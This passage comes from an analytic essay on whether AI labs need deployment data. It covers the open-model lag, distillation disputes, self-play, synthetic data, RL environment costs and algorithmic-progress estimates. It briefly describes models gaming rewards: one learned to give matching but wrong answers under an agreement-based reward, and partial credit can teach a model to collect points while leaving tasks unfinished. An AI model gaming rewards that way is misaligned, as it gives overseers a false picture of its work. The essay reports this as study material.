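Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models lagged behind closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which no model had been significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average rose to six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up with. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had found a lag of three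 months. Nearly all of the best open models now come from China, where developers have less compute as well as fewer foreign customers.

Other tests give different results, even for the same model. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are 4 to 7 months behind, compared with the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025.

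More recent figures are at the longer end. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, was 6 to 7 months behind. It also lists a September finding that open models trailed by about 7 months at reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Epoch AI and AISI use different cyber tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the lag has grown since the summer.

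The lag has lengthened on one measure and shortened on another, which we wouldn't expect if the leaders' usage data gave them a rapidly growing advantage. It is also unclear whether usage data explains the existing lag. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. With so much less compute, a company would probably be months behind even if it had all of Anthropic's customers.

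### What the benchmarks may miss

Benchmarks could hide an advantage if customers teach a model things that the tests leave out. The open models look worse on tests their developers couldn't have seen. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0 on SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, they scored 41.7 and 78.0. *How far behind are open models* compares two sets of benchmarks and estimates that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two.

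This is a serious reason to distrust the four-month figure, but it isn't good evidence that GLM-5.2 lacked users. PortBench scores a model by running hidden tests on its code, and a company could train a model on such tasks without having any customers. The difference more likely arises because developers who need attention train harder for the famous benchmarks. Some of it may also arise because researchers sometimes use outside hosts for open models, and those hosts may run them badly.

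Longer tasks come closer to real work. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as a model nearly seven months older, whereas on short hacking tasks it matched models only four months older. Reed would expect this pattern if long jobs need experience that short exercises can't supply. However, AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of the task.

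Open models can do very well when people choose between answers, as they do on Arena. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol there at front-end coding. Front-end code is the part of a website that visitors see, so voters can judge it by looking, but a hidden fault in a payment system wouldn't lose many votes. Soon afterwards, CAISI and AISI tested K3 on developing exploits for known vulnerabilities in Chrome, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind the leading American models.

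Cloutier and colleagues, who analyse the AI industry for SemiAnalysis, think K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic its money. They also say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration but suggests that R1 was less useful than its benchmark scores implied. If they are right about both, companies with few paying customers went from making models with impressive scores to making models that do useful work in about a year and a half. A proper comparison would give open and closed models the same unsorted jobs at many firms and check the results months later.

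### Training on a rival's model

A company can also benefit from another company's deployment. Suppose Anthropic trains Claude to check a configuration file before editing it because programmers complained that it didn't. A rival that trains its own model on Claude's answers can give it the same habit without receiving any complaints. This method, called distillation, doesn't separate what Claude learned from users from what it learned in simulation, so it can transfer both.

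Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted over 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. It said all three targeted Claude's most distinctive skills, such as coding, tool use and reasoning over many steps. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

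Anthropic concluded that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. It identified the companies from technical records that outsiders can't check, and it was also arguing for limits on chip exports to China at the time.

Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the effect varied a lot between the companies. In his reply to Anthropic, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he calls DeepSeek's share negligible. Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens if each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000. He thinks that many could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but doubts that it was a crucial factor. Ho rates the effect a little higher, and tentatively guesses that distillation can be worth as much as having several times more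 compute, though not the full tenfold difference.

RL needs on-policy data, which limits what a rival can copy. Moonshot can't do RL on Claude's attempts, so Kimi has to make its own. Lambert's later post *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that a stronger model's answers mainly help a model get started in a new field, and that most of the work remains after that. He expects distillation to matter less as developers do more RL.

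Lambert also says that the hardest part is now often finding good prompts, especially ones that come with an environment for later practice. A popular product would supply such prompts because its users bring it realistic problems every day, while a company without users has to buy or invent them. Deployment therefore still has a modest role in Lambert's account, even if rivals can copy the answers.

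The argument grew much more heated after Moonshot released K3. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable on a large scale to develop K3. He published no proof, and *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who objected to the lack of evidence. China's government had already rejected similar claims. Moonshot reportedly answered that Fable 5 had come out only 37 days before K3, too little time to train such a model on it. That reply comes from a post on a personal blog, *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper* (ignacyr), but Lambert independently thinks the timing makes it unlikely that K3 was distilled from Fable 5.

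K3 could still have learned from the output of older Claude models. It sometimes introduces itself as Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt found that it does so in a significant share of answers, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude, but doesn't show how much that text improved K3 or whether Moonshot collected it on purpose.

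### Copied methods and hired staff

Ideas spread between companies even when no one copies a model's answers. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several rivals built their own within months, and Ho has heard that Anthropic needed about two weeks. In biology, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite knowing only the outline of its design. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change employers.

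Ho doubts that this helps followers enough to offset a tenfold compute gap, partly because leaders copy too. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its methods for anyone to use. But copying can make this test unreliable even if it closes only part of the gap. If OpenAI learns from its users that people want agents to ask before deleting files, it will probably change its product, and competitors can see the change and train their own agents to ask.

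Some laboratories that catch up pass the benefit on to companies that build on their models. Cursor built Composer on Moonshot's Kimi, so if Moonshot did learn from Claude, Composer may have inherited some of what Claude learned from Anthropic's customers.

### One company's lead and the whole field

Generic drug manufacturers sell medicines without repeating the original trials on thousands of patients. This shows that the company that ran the trials can't keep the benefit to itself forever, but not that anyone could have developed the medicine without patients.

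DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have stayed within several months of companies with far more customers and compute, and Meta fell behind despite its large audience. This is fairly strong evidence that usage data, as companies have used it so far, doesn't give one firm a lasting lead in general capability. Patel's prediction that the leader will pull away could still come true, since it depends on continual learning that the large companies haven't yet released. But if rivals could distil a model that had learned from millions of jobs, they would get some of that learning too.

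We can learn little from the same evidence about whether the field as a whole could do without deployment. Every company in the table trained its models when ChatGPT or Claude already had millions of users and the web was filling up with their answers and people's complaints about them. To test Reed's view, we would need a company with no users and no access to its rivals' models, methods or former staff, and no such company exists.

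A model that overtook the leaders in some skill would be better evidence than one that caught up, because a follower can't copy an ability that nobody has yet. K3's wins on Arena are a small example, though they are in a kind of coding where a company can easily generate practice tasks and users judge the results mostly by appearance.

Leaders could make copying harder by keeping their best models to themselves or to selected customers, which Ho lists as one of the limits on distillation, but they would lose deployment experience. If a company did this for a year or two and still extended its lead, it would suggest that preventing rivals from copying its models mattered more to its lead than the experience it would have gained from public use.

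## Synthetic data, self-play and checkable tasks as substitutes

No AI company has built a leading model in isolation from users and rivals, so nobody knows how good such a model would be. It is easier to test whether a model needs users to learn a single skill, because companies teach some skills almost entirely with exercises that their staff, contractors or models created. If a model becomes excellent at one of these skills, it evidently didn't need users to learn it.

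Synthetic data, self-play and checkable tasks all rely on some input from outside the model, and that input largely determines which kinds of deployment experience they can replace.

### Self-play, from board games to code

In self-play, a model practises against itself or on problems it has set itself. AlphaZero is the classic example. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess but no human games. For each position, its network produced a probability for every legal move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the final result, $v$, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search then explored likely continuations and arrived at better move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Once the game ended with result $z$, training adjusted the weights $\theta$ to reduce

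$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term shrinks as the network predicts results more accurately. If it rated a position at 0.2 and went on to win, the term is 0.64, and training raises the estimate for similar positions. The second term moves the network's immediate choices towards those it reached by searching, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better choices to learn from.

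AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 chips generating games at once. The finished version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest.

AlphaZero didn't need a human opponent, but it did need a computer that could apply the rules exactly and identify the winner.

A language model that sets its own exercises needs another way to check its answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the programming language Python. The model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. If the program reverses a list of numbers and doubles each one, the model may have to predict the output for 1, 2, 3, which is 6, 4, 2, or find an input that produces 6, 4, 2. In a third kind of exercise, it sees several inputs with their outputs and has to write the program.

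The model also earns a reward for setting exercises of a useful difficulty. If a share $s$ of its attempts at an exercise succeed, the reward for setting it is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1-s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward for an exercise is 0.875 if the model solves it once in eight tries. The reward is zero if the model always or never solves it, because reinforcement learning works by comparing successes with failures.

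This raised a coding model with 7 billion weights from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests. Its overall average was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people. The "zero" in the title applies only to this stage of training, as the model had already trained on an enormous amount of human text and code. That earlier training seems to matter a lot. The overall gain was 13.2 points for a larger model from the same Qwen family but only 3.2 for Meta's Llama 3.1.

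Later work shows that such a loop can fail when its tasks aren't filtered. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a small model write programs and predict their output. They ran the loop with and without a filter that admitted only programs that ran properly and gave the same output twice. The model's accuracy was about 14% before training. It reached 67–71% with the filter and fell below 1% without it, whichever reward they used.

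One of the rewards depended only on whether the model's 16 answers to a question agreed. If all of them were "7", each earned full marks, even if the program printed 9. Without the filter, the model learned to give matching answers, but its accuracy collapsed. Rewarding correct answers didn't prevent the collapse, because the training pool filled with programs whose output could change between runs.

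When the filter let through 40% of the programs it should have rejected, accuracy on the trained task fell to 0.4%, but the average over a wider set of tests stayed slightly above its starting level. Anyone watching only that average could easily have missed the collapse. This is a small example of Reed's prediction that an isolated research loop would lose skill while its scores still looked fine.

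Even with the filter, the loop ran out of useful new exercises. In one run, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then slowly for another 280 as it went back over old exercises, and then stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the exercises it proposed were usable. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding exercises from outside. A stronger model would presumably think of more usable exercises, but we don't know how many more.

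*SCOPE* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended questions by letting the model that sets the tasks look up information. Given a text about the El Faro, a cargo ship that sank in a hurricane in 2015, an early version of the model generated questions about which hurricane it was and how many people died. A later version retrieved the investigation's findings and generated a question about whether the loss was an unavoidable accident or a preventable failure. That question has a good answer only because investigators worked out what happened. The model could learn from it without being deployed, but still needed a record of real events.

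### When synthetic data makes models better or worse

A simpler way to make synthetic data is to have a model answer many problems, discard the bad answers and train on the rest. According to Transformer, this works fairly well in mathematics and coding because checking an answer is easier than coming up with it.

The quality of the check matters most where the model is weakest. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. If the model is right 30% of the time, about 96% of the accepted answers are correct. If it is right 1% of the time, only about 34% are, so most of the new training data is wrong. A model therefore needs a much stricter check to learn something hard than to practise something it already does fairly well. Proof-checking software is strict enough. A person or another model would have to check a business plan, and accepting only 2% of bad plans would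 be a very good result.

A model that trains on its own unchecked output can get worse with each generation, which researchers call *model collapse*. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, using language models that learned from their predecessors' text. Rare things tend to disappear first. If a fact appears in one sentence in 10,000 and the model writes 10,000 sentences for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact.

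Collapse isn't inevitable, however. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models held up much better if each generation trained on the original data as well as all the synthetic data so far. In the simplest case they analysed mathematically, replacing the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. Keeping all of it limits the error to at most

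$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times what it was in the first generation. AI companies can easily keep their original data, so model collapse is a weak reason to think they will need users.

Coverage is a harder problem. A model can generate a million fictional insurance claims, but if it has no information that one insurer's software rejects claims filed on 29 February, a successor trained on those claims won't learn this from them.

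### Who builds RL environments, and at what price

Most office work has no tool like Python that can create and check exercises, so AI companies pay people to build training environments for it. Barber and Denain describe these environments in a post for Epoch AI's newsletter, based on interviews with 18 people in the business. An environment might imitate Excel and include hundreds of tasks, such as making a table of revenue by region, with a grader that compares each result with a correct one. Specialised start-ups build many of the environments, as do older data suppliers and the AI companies themselves.

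At Mechanize, the engineer who builds a coding task also writes its grader, which combines ordinary tests with instructions for a model that judges what the tests don't cover. A task takes a week. The first version is usually easy, and most of the time goes into making the grader fair and finding out why models fail.

In one flawed task, the model was told to push its work to the "main branch", and the grader checked that branch in the original project. The model had made its own copy of the project and pushed to the copy's main branch, so it scored zero. Mechanize wants failures that reveal a real weakness, such as settling an important design question alone when the model should have asked the people in charge.

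These are typical prices from Barber and Denain's interviews and the reports they cite:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000 |
| An especially complex software task (rare) | $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train ChatGPT Agent, and that companies reuse these training environments for later models.

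Training a model on a task can cost more than buying the task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per task, or $2,400 if a company uses the task in five training runs. They argue that it makes little sense to spend $2,400 of compute on a $100 task. They founded Mechanize, so they have an interest in higher task prices, but their reasoning is sound if better tasks teach models more.

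Money doesn't seem to be the main limit. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, enough for 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. But Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* claims that a shortage of realistic environments will soon hold RL back. Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs finds specialists scarce, and told Transformer that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop". He also doubts that recordings of experts at work would help much with present methods, because the recordings are too unstructured. A founder interviewed by Barber and Denain says instead that experts aren't that hard to find but are hard to manage and check. Either way, these companies need skilled staff more than they need millions of users.

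Deployment still helps task creators choose which tasks to build. One researcher told Barber and Denain that task creators need to know how people use AI tools. Cursor can learn this from its own users' sessions, while a start-up without users has to guess or ask.

AI might build more of the training environments itself. *Echoverse* (2026), a Microsoft report, describes a system that turns written specifications into working imitations of software and repairs them as a model trains in them. Training in 12 of these environments raised the score of a model with 9 billion weights from 36.5% to 67.1% across 14 sets of tests. But that model learned from a much larger one and still scored lower than it did, so the result doesn't show that the strongest models could improve in environments they had generated themselves.

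### What mathematics shows

Mathematics is the strongest case for substitutes. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a benchmark of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the benchmark in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problems between the two tests, and the later set has 43 problems instead of 50. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant solving only about 9% of the others.

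Astra probably learned very little of this from users. Hardly anyone can pose such a problem, and even fewer can tell whether the answer is right. A company can instead have its models attempt huge numbers of problems with known answers, or check their proofs by computer, as DeepMind did with AlphaProof.

We can't completely rule out a contribution from users. Some mathematicians work with ChatGPT, and they supply unusually good corrections when they point out gaps in proofs. OpenAI discloses that it trains on data from its products, and it hasn't published a comparison with a model trained without that data. Customers also paid for some of the compute. But it would be very surprising if ordinary chats accounted for much of the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

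Another explanation is that OpenAI trained for the test. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that AI companies treat popular benchmarks, including FrontierMath, as training goals, and pay up to millions of dollars for new data that looks practically identical to them. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems. So Astra may be worse at mathematics in general than its score implies. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but it gives little support to the view that models need deployment, because buying similar problems is itself a substitute for users.

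The rise is strong evidence that an AI company can improve a checkable skill from very poor to excellent in 14 months with little help from users, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same for skills nobody knows how to grade.

### Passing the tests and being accepted

Programming has automatic checks too, but they omit a lot of what programmers care about. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how much they omit. METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, written by AI agents, without telling them who or what had written each one.

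Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the scores from automatic tests. Reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were just badly written, but others broke something else or didn't fix the bug.

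Approval of the models' work rose along with their test scores, though possibly more slowly. Reed takes this result as evidence that a model's test scores can rise without its work becoming more acceptable, which goes further than the data support. Across all five models, approval gained about 10 percentage points a year less than test scores, which METR calls only weak evidence of a slower rise. Across only the models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was about 4 points a year, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. METR also doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now a year old.

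An AI company also may not need deployment to close the gap. METR paid the maintainers by the hour to review old problems in private copies of their projects. A company could do the same on a larger scale and train a model on the maintainers' decisions. Mechanize already looks for models that ignore a project's conventions. But a reviewer can't always see that a change will make the code hard to maintain in two years.

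Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. A model trained on such tests could learn to guess what the original programmer did.

### Whether RL adds ability

RL can only reinforce what a model already does at least occasionally. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want a model to succeed in at least 2–3% of its attempts at a new task, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. So RL might just make models do reliably what they could already do by luck, without teaching them anything new.

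Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with RL solved more problems than the original models when both had one attempt, but the original models solved more when both had enough attempts. This suggests that RL mostly made the models more reliable and may have made their answers less varied.

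In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on more kinds of task. The trained model learned to solve some puzzles that the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. So RL can apparently add ability, at least with enough training. Both papers are over a year old, and the leading companies now use far more RL than either study involved.

Reliability can also produce new abilities. Suppose a job has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will finish the job about once in 1,000 attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will finish about 60% of the time, even though it could already do each step some of the time. The company can then make that job one step of a longer one.

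Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't help when the model has no idea how to start. Interconnects argues that current RL suits subjects the model has already met in pretraining, and that using it to learn entirely new ones is an open research problem. If so, the lack of records of real work that Reed describes is a problem for RL too, because a model that has never seen anything like a job may never succeed at it by chance. But a few expert demonstrations could be enough to get it started.

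### Transfer to untrained tasks

These substitutes would be much more powerful if practice at checkable tasks improved a model at other tasks. Absolute Zero seems to offer some of the best evidence that it can. Its models practised only on code but improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics, while models trained with RL on coding problems collected by people improved by only 0.65 points on average.

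That comparison exaggerates the advantage of self-play. Four of the six comparison models started from a version of Qwen that had already been trained to follow instructions and scored 37.0 on mathematics before further RL. One of the self-play models started from the untuned version at 27.5 and finished at 38.4, only 1.4 points above where those four started. The other self-play model started from a coding model and gained 15.2 points, while the two comparison models that started from the same coding model gained about four. Some of the 15.2-point gain may have been ability that any decent training would have brought out.

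Transfer between skills is also hard to predict. A founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't improve other skills as much. Interconnects describes a lucky case in which a small amount of synthetic data on following instructions also improved a model's mathematics and reasoning. These results involve neighbouring subjects with clear answers. None of these experiments tested transfer between more distant skills, such as whether practice at code makes a model better at negotiating a lease.

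### Long tasks in simulated offices

Scores on long office tasks need particular care because some count only finished work and others give partial credit. If an agent gets each step of a 20-step task right 97% of the time, it will average 97% in partial credit but finish only 54% of such tasks. The two measures can also differ widely for human work. METR's reviewers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to acceptable on average, but approved only 68% of them.

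*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) simulates a software company with 175 tasks in areas such as programming, finance and personnel. In results added in 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 30% of the tasks and scored 39% with partial credit. Newer models surely do better, so the gap between the two scores is now more informative than either score. A customer usually needs the completion rate. Partial credit can be more useful for training, because a model that almost never finishes a task would otherwise have almost nothing to learn from. But it can also teach a model to earn points for easy steps and leave the job unfinished.

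The table gives rough judgements about where substitutes should work well. Substitutes are most promising in the rows near the top, where a company can check the work and see the consequences quickly.

| Kind of task | Can a computer check success? | Can a company simulate the setting? | How long do the consequences take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a known answer or a formal proof | Yes | Yes | Seconds |
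| Small AI experiments with a measurable goal | Yes | It can run the real thing | Minutes to days |
| Fixing a bug | Mostly, but tests miss bad style and some faults | Yes | Minutes, or years for maintenance problems |
| Routine work in office software | Often | Mostly, if the copy is faithful | Minutes to weeks |
| Tidying a home with a robot | Partly | Partly, since homes and objects vary a lot | Minutes |
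| Choosing the design of a large training run | Partly | Only on a smaller scale | Weeks to months |
| Drafting a contract | Only for things like missing clauses | Partly | Years, if there is a dispute |
| Launching a new product | Only from sales afterwards | Poorly | Months to years |

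## Whether a better learning method can be found inside a laboratory

Davidson's plan is to first find a learner as sample-efficient as a person, which avoids the need to simulate contract disputes or product launches. Forecasters who expect this to happen quickly usually extrapolate *algorithmic progress*, the yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Automated researchers could plausibly speed up that fall if it came mostly from better ways of learning, but if it came mostly from better training data, the trend is much weaker evidence of how soon anyone will find a better learner. Davidson accepts in the Forethought essay that better data may well explain a large fraction of the trend. He adds that if data becomes much harder to improve once the loop starts, forecasts of the loop, including his own, have been too aggressive.

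### Old models on new data

Researchers measure algorithmic progress with a *compute multiplier*. If last year's method needs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations to score 50% on a test and this year's needs 2 × 10¹⁸, the new method has a multiplier of 4. The multiplier is the same whether the improvement came from a better network or from removing bad web pages from the training data.

In September 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast published an experiment by Patel and a co-author that separates the effect of the recipe for building a model from the effect of its training data. Millidge had proposed a similar experiment in 2025 and said he would bet that data mattered more. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and his co-author took a published recipe and a public collection of text. The recipes, which run from OpenAI's GPT-2 to the Allen Institute's OLMo-2, specify details such as the network's design and the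 rule for adjusting its weights. The earliest text collection contains web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest contains pages that a trained classifier selected as the most useful from scrapes of the whole web.

Researchers trained models using old recipes on new text and new recipes on old text, with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Newer text made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains equal about 3.6 and 1.9 doublings, so newer text contributed roughly two-thirds of the progress.

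The combined gain is smaller than the product of the two separate gains. The reported rate of 1.57-fold a year comes to about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would make the 2025 recipe with the 2025 text 44 times as efficient as the 2019 pair. The paper calls the gains mostly independent because adding one effect for the recipe and another for the text explained 88% of the variation in test scores, but that result concerns scores rather than efficiency.

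The experiment was also tiny, with its largest runs using about 50 million times less compute than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Small models have little spare capacity, so bad text probably hurts them more, while a large model may learn more from a bigger collection of text with lower average quality. Much of the research on model design has gone into making huge training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, and small runs can't show that benefit. Patel and his co-author left out synthetic data, expert demonstrations and RL, the source of many recent gains.

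The result depends on the test as well. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, did much worse than the older pages from Reddit. Patel and his co-author suggest that such documents don't help much with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. So data is "better" partly because it resembles the test, and that kind of improvement won't help a model learn a job that has no test.

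Even if data had the same effect on the largest models, this wouldn't show that progress depends on deployment. Most of these collections are selections from the same scrape of the web, so the gains came from learning which pages to keep. Greenblatt notes that automated researchers could also learn which pages to keep, by training models on different selections and comparing the results. In an August 2026 interview with Patel, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat*, he said such gains are better described as algorithmic.

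Greenblatt seems right about filtering, and a research-only loop could do a lot of it. But filtering a fixed collection can only help so much, and it can't add records of work that nobody wrote down.

### Gains that came from scale

In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho looked at the wider evidence. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At a tenfold rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released nearly six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models' designs aren't that different. He thinks better data explains a lot of the measured progress, and that much of the rest may come from a few old inventions that help more as training runs get bigger.

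Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026) how an invention that helps more at larger scales can distort the measured trend in algorithmic progress. Suppose a new network design is 10 times as efficient as the old one in training runs of 2018's size and 100 times as efficient in runs of 2025's size. A study of models over those years could report another tenfold improvement in algorithms even if nobody invented anything in between.

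Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated how much of the trend came from effects like this. Ho and others had earlier put algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from small models, most were worth less than twofold. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design, grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they required more accurate predictions. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, that advantage is 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data contributes another factor of 3.7, and the other innovations a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold.

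That leaves a 6.5-fold gap. One of the co-authors has since objected to crediting it to data. It could equally come from better ways of splitting text into tokens, from many small innovations, or from errors in the extrapolation, which starts from Transformers with at most 29 million weights. Data may also have contributed more than 6.5-fold, because the estimates are based on how well models predict text, and better data probably improves their performance on actual tasks much more than their text prediction. The paper therefore doesn't conflict with Patel's experiment, which tested models on questions.

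Byrnes guesses that, apart from the Transformer and a better balance of model size and data, improvements to the core learning method have probably produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018. He admits he has no experience training language models. A commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six innovations. The commenter listed many others, including a newer rule for adjusting weights that may give a twofold gain by itself. Gundlach replied that many of these came after the period the paper covers.

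As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on one set of tests. It costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might be the product of a 6-fold saving from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from more efficient software and 8-fold from better data. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so the breakdown shows only that his account is possible.

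A research-only loop has a roughly fixed stock of chips, so the importance of scale is a bigger problem for it than the importance of data. Ho concluded that an accelerating loop was less likely than he had thought, though still possible. He also notes that the scale problem may apply less to progress from data, and that better RL environments alone could conceivably drive a loop.

Scale also makes good ideas harder to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an innovation could look useless or even harmful in small experiments and still be valuable in large ones. A company with thousands of automated researchers would presumably have them try most ideas on small models first, so they might discard an innovation as important as the Transformer.

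### Learning from less data

Compute multipliers don't directly measure sample efficiency. Training on the same text four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 essay. Repeating text greatly reduces the amount a model needs but saves no compute. Filtering web text saves compute but doesn't make the model better at learning an unfamiliar job.

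The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment allows a rough estimate of how sample efficiency has changed. Companies that want the most from their compute usually increase model size and training text in equal proportion. A 3.7-fold saving in compute therefore cuts the text needed by a factor of about 1.9, since $\sqrt{3.7}$ is about 1.9. So six years of published improvements to model recipes roughly halved the text that a small model needs.

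Patel estimates in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay on data that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. Closing even a 100,000-fold gap would require halving the data needed about 17 times, which would take a century at that rate. This calculation is crude and based on very small models, but it suggests that more improvements of the same size and pace won't produce a learner as efficient as a person.

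Ho and his co-authors tried to measure this more directly by estimating how much past progress in language models came from needing less data and how much from needing fewer weights. Most of it seemed to come from needing less data. Ho calls this weak evidence, because the margins of error were very wide and small changes to the calculation sometimes reversed the result. A model may also need less data simply because the data is better.

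Building bigger models would help only up to a point. The Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula, predicts the error of a model with $N$ weights trained on $D$ tokens:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

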